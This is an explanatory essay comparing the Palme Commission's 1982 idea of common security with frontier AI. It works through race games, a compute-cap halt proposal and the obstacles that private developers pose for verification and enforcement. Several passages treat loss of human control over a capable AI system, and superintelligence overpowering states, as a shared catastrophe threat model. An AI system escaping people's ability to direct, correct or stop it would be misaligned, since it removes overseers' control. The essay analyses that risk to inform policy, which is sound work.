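# Common security and advanced AI: the problem of private developers and large economic gains

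## What common security is and what it took for granted

Common security is the view that a state cannot gain lasting safety at its rival's expense, so rivals must seek it together. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out the idea in 1982 in response to the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some researchers and diplomats now make a similar argument about advanced artificial intelligence. But the nuclear weapons that worried Palme belonged to governments and earned them no income. Most advanced AI is built by companies, and it is expected to bring large economic and military gains.

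### The Palme Commission and its argument

The Palme Commission, formally the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, began work in September 1980. By then the blocs had more or less stopped talking except to accuse each other, as Palme told the UN General Assembly in his *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), and the Commission hoped to revive dialogue. Its seventeen members came from NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, neutral states and the developing world. They included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, a specialist in American affairs who sat on the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in the *Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, reports that another member, the West German Egon Bahr, has claimed credit for the term "common security". Five members had led states or governments and five more had served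 in cabinets, but all took part in a personal capacity. Palme said that they looked for what they had in common instead of trying to establish who was guilty of what.

The Palme Commission adopted its report in April 1982. The United Nations circulated it in 1983, in French as *Sécurité collective*.

Their argument starts from the claim that nobody can win a nuclear war. The members questioned experts and doctors and travelled to Hiroshima, where they heard from four survivors of the 1945 bombings. They concluded that the destruction would be so great that "victory" would have no meaning. They also rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. A planner who believed in one would have to assume that leaders stay rational under intense pressure, that command systems and the people running them keep working, and that societies hold together amid unprecedented devastation.

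A country that built more missiles remained as exposed as before, because no known technology could reliably stop a nuclear attack. The Palme Commission thought such a technology was unlikely to appear in the foreseeable future.

But the new missiles alarmed the other side. A rival tends to read a build-up as a sign of hostile intent, and may also fear that the stronger side will be tempted to use its advantage. So it builds more weapons of its own, and political tension rises. At the extreme, one government decides to strike first because it believes that war is coming and that the military balance will only get worse for it. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to defend itself make its rival less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off.

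If superiority is useless and pursuing it is dangerous, neither side can be safe unless the other is too. Palme said of political and ideological opponents that "they can survive only together". The Commission expected the ideological conflict between East and West to continue and asked only that states keep it from turning into war or preparation for war. It based its case for restraint as much on self-interest as on respect for the other side's rights.

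The argument needs both the security dilemma and the separate premise that a nuclear war cannot be won. The security dilemma explains why an arms race is dangerous, but a state that expected to win outright might accept the danger. If victory is impossible, no state can justify the race that way. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022. The Commission influenced Moscow partly through Arbatov. According to the International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* (2022), his memoir describes how the Commission's discussions changed his view of the world and how he in turn influenced Gorbachev.

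The report turned the argument into six principles:

1. All nations have a legitimate right to security.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations. States keep the right to defend themselves and, under the UN Charter, to help a victim of aggression.
3. Restraint should govern national policy, and states should stop seeking advantage through armaments.
4. Military superiority does not bring security. The goal should be parity, meaning a rough equality that allows for geography and history, at the lowest possible level of arms.
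5. Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality, with special attention to the weapons that most worry the other side.
6. Governments should avoid "linkage", the practice of making arms talks depend on a rival's behaviour elsewhere.

The Commission itself qualified the sixth principle. It accepted that arms talks would not get far unless the parties also looked for wider political compromises.

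### Deterrence and collective security

Under deterrence, a state is safe because its rival fears retaliation. Palme objected that nobody can make deterrence foolproof and that an international order based on armaments may suddenly crumble. He wanted a commitment to joint survival to replace the threat of mutual destruction.

The Commission did not break with deterrence as completely as this suggests. It asked for a new strategic arms treaty with "essential parity at substantially lower and more stable levels of forces", a passage that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*. Such a treaty would have left both superpowers able to destroy each other for years to come. The Commission's reasoning also rests on the same fact as deterrence, that neither side can defend itself. Some later supporters have therefore read common security as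 a case for small, stable deterrent forces, in which neither side threatens the other's ability to retaliate. Others have taken Palme at his word and want to end deterrence.

In 1983 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a conference to examine common security critically. The resulting book, *Policies for Common Security* (1985), devotes one of its four parts to deterrence. "The death of deterrence", by A. Krass, appears in that part alongside a paper by Thomas Schelling, an economist who had done much to build deterrence theory. The book's other contributors include Bahr and a Soviet author, V. V. Zagladin. SIPRI's modest version of the core idea is that no country can obtain security in the long run simply by deciding alone on its own military deployments, because its security also depends on how potential adversaries react. This version is easier to accept than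 Palme's because a believer in deterrence can agree with all of it.

Common security is different from collective security, though the names are easy to confuse and the UN's French translators used *sécurité collective* for Palme's term. Under collective security, as the UN Charter sets it out, the members of a group give up force among themselves and pledge to defend any member that is attacked. *Promoting Security*, by the Commission on Global Governance, a later international panel, describes collective security as inherently military and common security as the view that safety will not last until all share it. Collective security needs many states willing to fight an aggressor, whereas two rivals can practise common security alone, without promising to fight for anyone. Palme wanted both. He proposed that the UN send observers and troops to border conflicts in the Third World before fighting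 broke out, which he called a first step towards collective security.

### The conditions behind the argument

Common security looked plausible in 1982 partly because of four facts about nuclear weapons. Both sides feared the same disaster, extra warheads made no money, the weapons could be counted, and states owned them. The Commission explicitly argued that both sides faced the same disaster. It discussed the cost of arms and the difficulty of comparing arsenals at length, but did not present them as conditions for its argument. It seems to have assumed state ownership. Much of this list is therefore a reconstruction, made with hindsight and with AI in mind.

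The Palme Commission was clear that a nuclear war would spare no country and that, because states shared the danger, they had to pursue their security together.

The Commission treated military spending as an economic burden. It estimated this spending at about 650 billion dollars a year worldwide, more than 5 percent of all national income, and described the paradox that the more a country arms against outside threats, the more it exposes itself to economic stagnation and social breakdown at home. Disarmament would therefore save money as well as lives. This implies, though the Commission had no reason to say so, that a government lost no income by giving up a warhead.

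This is true of warheads but of little else. Conventional arms had a busy export market, and the Commission wanted suppliers and buyers to negotiate limits on it. Nuclear technology also produced electricity. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the Commission proposed that international "banks" hold the sensitive parts of the nuclear fuel cycle and that all nations join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced the bomb. So in 1982 the Commission already had to find a way to control a dangerous technology without giving up its civilian uses.

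Nuclear forces were hard to count and compare. The Commission estimated the world's stockpile at more than 40,000 weapons and perhaps as many as 50,000. It thought American and Soviet forces were roughly equal overall but difficult to compare. The Soviet Union had put most of its resources into land-based missiles and almost none into long-range bombers, while the United States had spread its effort more evenly, so either country could look superior depending on what an analyst counted. Palme concluded that only the parties themselves could define parity, by negotiating.

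In 1982, the nuclear powers could count large objects such as missiles well enough to bargain over them. Nuclear material was harder to account for, because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium do not come in such conspicuous units. More than a decade later, Steinbruner (1995), in *Comprehensive Disclosure of Fissionable Materials*, was still exploring how states might account for it exactly. Two veterans of the Palme Commission were involved in that paper. Vance co-chaired the body that requested it, and David Owen, a former British foreign secretary, helped to prepare it.

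State ownership is the condition with the least support in the text, probably because nobody questioned it. The six principles refer to nations and national policy. A government that signed a treaty could carry it out by giving orders to its own armed forces. When Palme thanked the groups that had built public support for disarmament, he named churches, doctors, trade unions and scientists, but no companies. Forty years later, when three organisations published an updated report, Sharan Burrow of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) said in the ITUC's *Common Security 2022* (2022) that common security requires a new social contract between peoples, governments and business.

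### Frontier AI and the dangers that rivals share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, program, analyse data and carry out tasks for a user. They are dual-use, meaning that the same system has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. The companies and laboratories that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

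Sophia Hatz's research group on nuclear disarmament and AI writes in Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse by malicious actors, accelerating arms races or the erosion of human control. These dangers involve rivals in different ways.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. If people lost control of a sufficiently capable system, the harm would not stay in the country that built it, so each government has a stake in how careful the other side's developers are. This comes closest to the interdependence that the Palme Commission described. Preventing misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist group that gets hold of a powerful model, requires less of the rivals, because neither has to give up an advantage over the other. War over a lead in AI is an instance of the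 security dilemma. A government that expects its rival's AI to bring decisive military superiority may be tempted to attack while it still can. The Commission saw the same fear of a worsening balance behind pre-emptive war.

There is some evidence that rivals share these fears. Leading scientists from East and West have jointly warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, in a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. There are also signs of official agreement. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites China's published framework for frontier risks and a remark by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol on the most advanced models. It adds that India and many poorer countries care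 more about who gets access to such models. The common fear is weaker than it was in 1982, because Palme and his colleagues could talk to survivors of a nuclear attack, whereas an AI catastrophe on that scale is still a forecast, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

Most people who apply Palme's reasoning to AI don't call it common security. The scientists in Noema call AI safety a "global public good". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) doesn't use the term either, but its logic is similar. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while keeping today's safe applications available. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would cap the computation used to train a model and track the specialised chips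 that perform it, much as arms control agreements count missiles. The term "common security" does appear in Chinese official doctrine, including statements on AI governance, but as part of a broader formula about sovereignty and development rather than a specific reference to Palme's bargain between armed rivals.

In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva centre, argues that the two powers should treat each other as allies against this one danger. He was responding to Donald Trump, who had said of the AI race the month before, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger finds such talk worrying because the risks are so extreme. Trump's claim also directly contradicts Palme's first premise. The Commission could tell both superpowers that victory was meaningless, but a president who believes that victory in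 AI is possible and worth a great deal has a reason to race that the 1982 argument does not counter.

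## How large gains change the incentive to hold back

A government may want to race even if it doubts that anyone can win, because AI is expected to bring economic growth to the country that comes second as well as the one that comes first. The Palme Commission did not have to deal with this motive, because warheads produced no income. A simple game shows how this income changes the problem.

### A game between two states

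Suppose that two rival states each choose whether to hold back from the most dangerous AI development or to race ahead with it. The result depends on a few quantities:

- g is the economic gain that a state forgoes by holding back.
- a is the military edge that a state gets by racing alone.
- d is the loss that a state suffers by falling behind.
- L is the loss that both states suffer in a shared catastrophe, such as a loss of control.
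- p1 is the probability of that catastrophe if one state races, and p2 is the probability if both do.

If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone gets g + a − p1·L. Its rival gets −d − p1·L, since it falls behind and would suffer just as much from a catastrophe. If both race, neither gains a military edge and each gets g − p2·L.

Let L = 100, p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.2, a = 5 and d = 20. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the incentives shift as g grows, and are not estimates of the real odds.

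| Gain forgone (g) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −30 | −20 | Trust dilemma |
| 15 | 0 | 10 | −30 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 0 | 20 | −30 | 5 | No common interest in restraint |

With no economic gain at stake, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. A state would lose 5 by racing alone, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does. But if it expects the rival to race, it would rather race too and lose 20 than fall behind and lose 30. Each government therefore mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back.

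At g = 15 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. A state now earns 10 by racing alone, so it races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Each then ends up with −5, though both would get 0 if they held back. An agreement can still help them, but only if the penalty for cheating is large enough to cancel the gain of 10.

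At g = 25, two states that race get 5 each, which is more than they would get from restraint, even with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Neither has any reason to want a treaty, so they lack the shared interest in restraint that common security depends on.

The game changes at g = 5, where the gain plus the military edge equals the expected loss from racing alone (g + a = p1·L), and again at g = 20, where the gain equals the expected loss from racing together (g = p2·L). Game theorists call the order of payoffs above the second threshold "Deadlock". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same name for a single round of its own AI race game. If cutting corners in that game carried no risk of losing everything, two players who always did so would earn 68 each over the whole race, compared with 59 each for two who always played safe.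 Under the paper's formulas, a pair that always plays safe earns more only when that risk exceeds about 13 percent.

Economic gains make it harder for states to hold back well before g reaches 5. In a trust dilemma, a state holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the numbers above, the confidence it needs is (10 + g)/15, which is 67 percent at g = 0, 87 percent at g = 3 and 100 percent at g = 5. Larger gains therefore require the parties to be better at verifying that others are keeping the agreement.

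The two states may also value the gains differently. Suppose one expects 15 and the other expects nothing. The first races regardless. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but it races too, to avoid falling behind. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think enthusiasm is currently uneven, with American leaders talking of a race they must win and China not yet seeming determined to race to superintelligence.

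The game treats each state as a single decision-maker and sets aside the fact that companies would collect much of the gain.

### Is a superintelligence race a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it is. The paper responds to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, through something like the Manhattan Project, and it grants two of their assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even a nuclear power's deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

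Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumptions make racing reckless. A rival that foresaw its own defeat might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Progress fast enough to produce a decisive advantage would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be ruinous. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

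They conclude that each state would rather nobody built it. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The table fits their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose racing, but present their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In this version, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. The two tables rank only the top two outcomes differently, so the dispute is over whether a government would rather race alone or have nobody race.

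In terms of the game above, Katzke and Futerman need p1·L to be larger than g + a.

A decisive military advantage should make *a* very large, which would favour racing. The example keeps *a* small by assuming that states want to survive and have no wish to dominate, a view political scientists call defensive realism. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If a government valued domination enough to raise *a* from 5 to 12, the example would be a prisoner's dilemma even without any economic gain.

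Their argument also requires that a state racing alone run a serious risk. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and suggest that a "non-negligible probability" of disaster would make both sides prefer restraint. That condition is too weak. If leaders put the risk at 1 percent with one racer and 2 percent with two, a state in the example gains 4 by racing alone even at g = 0, and the two states no longer have a common interest in restraint once g exceeds 2.

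An example from Katzke and Futerman shows the difficulty. An American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. This government races, though it cares only about survival. On those figures, it would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

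Finally, their payoffs leave out the economic gain. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the civilian economy, so that a state could give it up and keep the rest of its AI. They even suggest that a race would draw resources away from medical research and consumer products, which would make g negative. If they are wrong about this separation, a high g can turn their trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma or worse, even if they are right about everything else.

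The size of the prize matters in other models too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the cost of catastrophe against it, so doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the catastrophe. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause regardless of its rival only if the catastrophe were nearly 9 times as bad. Between these thresholds the states face a trust dilemma, in which each does better to pause only if the other does. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold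 drops to about 0.8.

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, reach broadly similar conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. According to a summary by the economist David Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that restraint becomes stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the first mover's advantage.

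Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks that this holds only before the race begins. Once a rival is racing, its failure would ruin everyone whether or not the other state joins in, so the prospect of catastrophe no longer deters that state, however large the catastrophe would be. The game above gives the same result if p1 equals p2, because a state facing a racing rival chooses between g − p·L and −d − p·L, and the p·L terms cancel. If a second racer adds to the danger, they don't cancel, but the added expected loss deters a state only if it exceeds g + d, the total that the state would lose by staying out. In the example, the added expected loss is 10, while staying out would lose the state 20 even if g were zero.

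Tan's argument is a good reason not to rely on fear alone to stop a race. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that stops both sides together, because a state comparing mutual restraint with racing alone still has to count all the risk it would create by racing.

In all these models, leaders' beliefs about the risks and gains are what matter in practice. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters by scientists, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. However, most of the government action they cite came before Trump returned to office, and his administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the AI race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,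 which favours a halt, concedes that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to one.

### How large the gains might be

Some leaders of frontier developers have suggested that AI will soon raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 percent a year, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security. After a decade, an economy would be about 1.2 times as large if it grew at 2 percent a year, 2.6 times at 10 percent, and 6.2 times at 20 percent. A government that believed these forecasts would see holding back as a very large sacrifice.

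Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers considered what would happen once AI outperformed humans at most tasks. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within the following five years.

Economists who study AI tend to be more cautious. They point out that the supply of chips and data centres limits growth, and that firms have usually been slow to adopt new technologies. Even a very good idea has to go through procurement and production before it brings economic gains. CNAS reports that some researchers have begun to find signs of AI's effects in American productivity and employment figures, but that others dispute the findings.

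The commercial evidence is also mixed. Chip makers have already earned substantial revenue from the boom, but companies that sell models and applications are still looking for a reliable way to make a profit, and CNAS considers it an open question whether they will find one. Investors nevertheless keep committing large sums. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

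Capital spending shows what companies hope to earn, which may be very different from what they will earn. But those hopes are enough to start a race, because a government that overestimates g will race just as readily as one that estimates it correctly. The highest estimates come from people who are selling the technology.

Military demand is easier to observe. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) describes how Ukrainian forces use AI to find targets in satellite images and drone footage almost in real time. He puts Ukraine's successful drone strikes in 2025 at more than 800,000. In December 2025, the US Defense Department published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027, a number he considers far too low. He expects superpower status to require investment comparable to the Cold War nuclear programmes.

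Ferguson invests in AI companies, and many of his figures count drones regardless of the software they run. The figures help explain why armed forces want more AI, but a drone that finds its own target is far from superintelligence. The military value of superintelligence is guesswork. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could locate hidden submarines or stop every incoming missile, which would make a and d very large. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts.

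The distinction that matters for an agreement on restraint is between what today's AI can deliver and what only more advanced systems could, and very little of this evidence separates the two.

### Keeping today's AI and halting what comes next

The main reply to the economic objection is that a state would give up only the gains from whatever the agreement forbids, not all the gains from AI. Suppose that AI is worth 25 in the game above. If permitted uses preserve 10 of this, the forgone gain falls to 15, and the two states move from having no common interest in restraint to a prisoner's dilemma. If permitted uses preserve more than 20, the trust dilemma returns. So on these invented numbers, an agreement would have to preserve more than four-fifths of the value of AI for reassurance alone to sustain it. Payments to states that hold back could cover some of the difference.

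*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in detail how such a halt could work. It measures the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Countries in the agreement would ban any new run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

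The parties would also locate the world's AI chips. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The agreement would forbid research that makes general-purpose models more capable, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

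The MIRI researchers expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades. They admit that it would mean giving up useful capabilities and America's technological lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Slow adoption strengthens the case for a halt. If firms need years to make full use of the systems they already have, a halt costs them little at first. But the cost grows as they run out of new uses for old models and miss out on more improvements, so a proposal that keeps g low for five years may not keep it low for thirty.

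The harder problem is separating safe uses of AI from dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a clear line between the two. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so a country can renounce both and still have nuclear electricity. The United States has pursued nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly this basis. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

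Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general and would leave military drones and similar systems to separate agreements. But they think superintelligence is different. They rely on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that a dual-use technology is easiest to control when both inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which would make it stand out, and no business depends on a system that does not exist yet.

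The limit in MIRI's proposal casts doubt on this, because it is meant to stop superintelligence but would also stop a good deal of ordinary product development. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both are over the limit. Companies could keep using these models, but they could not train a successor on the same scale.

MIRI's researchers set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system. Negotiators could set a higher limit and preserve more of the commercial value, but they would then accept some risk of catastrophe even if everyone complied. The game assumes that mutual restraint is perfectly safe. Until scientists know more precisely where the danger begins, negotiators can lower g only by accepting more of that risk.

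A fixed legal limit on training computation would also allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit would match one that needs 27 times as much computation today. Some advances come faster, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by one estimate brought a sevenfold improvement on its own. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit until it reached ordinary consumer computers, or stop research into better algorithms. This is why the MIRI researchers include a research ban, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

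Permitted uses also keep chips running that could train a forbidden system. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than 6 months, so its rival would have less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. These figures are also illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed growth in computing power.

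Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would solve this problem, since anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The MIRI researchers consider this option but choose to keep the chips, because today's AI needs them to run.

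## What changes when companies hold the technology

A government that agrees to hold back must also stop the companies that do the work, and companies now build nearly all the leading systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Industry produced 87 of them, or 91.6 percent. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

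Epoch's researchers choose the notable models by hand, so their list doesn't include every model, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier one. But industry also accounts for the largest training runs, so its share of frontier AI is probably even higher than its share of the list.

### Why a firm may race when its government would not

Suppose g = 4 in the earlier game between two states, with the other numbers unchanged. A state that races alone gets 4 + 5 − 10 = −1, so if its rival holds back, it does better to hold back too.

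One of the country's frontier developers would keep 3 of the 4 in economic gains, and the rest would go to customers, workers and the tax authorities. A catastrophe that costs the country 100 would cost the firm only 5, because its owners cannot lose more than they have invested. The firm therefore expects 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 from racing and nothing from holding back. If the rival country's firms race too, the risk doubles, but the firm still expects 2 from racing. If everyone else held back, a firm would prefer to do the same only if it bore more than 30 of the 100.

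The firm's loss is only 5 because its executives, who would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, each mainly count their own loss. The 100 adds up the losses of a whole population. Some people in the industry admit that its incentives are a problem. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?* that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the Vatican that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money shape the technology.

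The mismatch matters only when the government wants restraint. At g = 15, the government and the firm both want to race. At g = 4, only the firm does, and the government could deter it with an expected penalty above 2.5. If inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 10, and a firm that owns only 5 could not pay it. A government would therefore have to prevent violations as well as punish them, which requires knowing what the firm is doing and having the legal power to stop it.

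### An agreement in five steps

Private ownership complicates every step of making an agreement work. Governments have to see the danger, negotiate limits, bind the people who do the work, verify that they comply and enforce the rules if they don't.

Governments may not see the danger because they don't know what a laboratory has built. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, points out that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. The laboratories also publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

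In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that some of the cryptography in current use was weaker than people had thought. It had learned this from leading AI companies, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Anthropic had made its own discovery with unreleased models. The government therefore depended on private firms to tell it about a weakness in systems that protect its own secrets. The outcome was fairly reassuring, since the companies came forward and US agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

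Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, was meant to give the government earlier access to models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This is voluntary under the order, although Fried describes it as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

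The access period also depends on a planned release. Developers can ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research has no release date to trigger the access period. Loss of control could begin with such a model. And the order covers cyber capabilities, which are only one of the dangers that rivals share.

A government that doesn't know what its own laboratories are doing can tell a rival little about them, which makes negotiation harder. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards to assume the worst. He thinks the two countries probably cannot agree on binding, enforceable limits for now, and that the most important decisions will be made within each country.

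Companies can influence those decisions. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a report that Leading the Future, a political action committee, raised more than $125 million in a year. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee argues that AI rules would stifle innovation and help China gain superiority. Trump made a similar argument in May 2026 when he postponed an earlier version of his executive order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

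Companies do not all lobby for the same thing. In May 2026 Anthropic urged Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports and "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A developer can therefore be very worried about safety and still oppose the parity that Palme wanted. The industry also does not always win. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025.

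An agreement between two governments binds only them. A government can order its own missile forces to stand down, but it needs legal authority to stop a private company from training a model. Order 14409 creates no such authority, and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The White House had already urged Congress in March to prevent the states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator. An American president who wanted to cap training runs, as the MIRI researchers propose, would probably need a new law.

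Verification would require inspectors to look at trade secrets. To confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model, they might need to examine its code, its data and records of its chips' activity. Companies worry about this even when the inspectors work for their own government, and Order 14409 promises companies confidentiality and intellectual property protection. The Congressional Research Service says that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

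Companies would be less willing to accept international inspectors, because some might come from countries where their competitors are based. American developers already accuse Chinese firms of copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Chemical plant inspectors handle a similar problem through managed access, a set of rules that lets a site show compliance while protecting its trade secrets.

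Whether a government can enforce the rules after a violation depends on how the company has released its model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It could do this because the models ran on servers it controlled.

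If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The company cannot recall the copies, and a government that ordered them destroyed could not be confident that they were all gone. Palme's negotiators, by contrast, could expect a dismantled missile to stay dismantled. Enforcement for models with published weights therefore has to come before release. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 45 were available online through their developers, the most common type of release. Unrestricted publication of the weights was the second most common.

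### Ferguson's two races

Ferguson argues that two AI races are under way, one between companies and one between superpowers, and that nobody controls either. He counts about five serious corporate competitors and compares them with the five Mafia families that fought over New York in the 1950s and 1960s. He compares the race between the United States and China, which he considers more dangerous, with the nuclear arms race of the same period.

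He proposes that the superpowers negotiate arms control that covers AI, including rules to stop the most capable models from spreading to others. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because he argues that criminals and adversaries are certain to use them. He expects that easing tension between the superpowers would calm the companies by reducing their need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior".

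That last claim is doubtful. An agreement between the superpowers would reduce the military edge a state could win (a) and the loss it would suffer by falling behind (d). The firm considers neither of these when it weighs its profits against what it could lose in a catastrophe. In the example, a truce would even make racing slightly more attractive to the firm, raising its expected payoff from 2 to 2.5, because the rival country's developers would no longer add to the risk. American companies would still compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers.

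Ferguson's own history also supports this. Diplomacy steadied the nuclear race through arms control in the 1970s and 1980s, but the Mafia wars continued until prosecutors used criminal law to break up the families' governing commission in the mid-1980s.

Less tension with China could still help indirectly. Politicians who no longer feared losing to China would find it harder to reject domestic rules on that ground, and might pass the laws that an agreement would still need. A private pact of the kind Ferguson wants could also benefit the strongest firm. He is suspicious of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations early access to a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic presented this as a precaution, but Ferguson sees it as a threat to the company's rivals.

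### State power over developers in the United States and China

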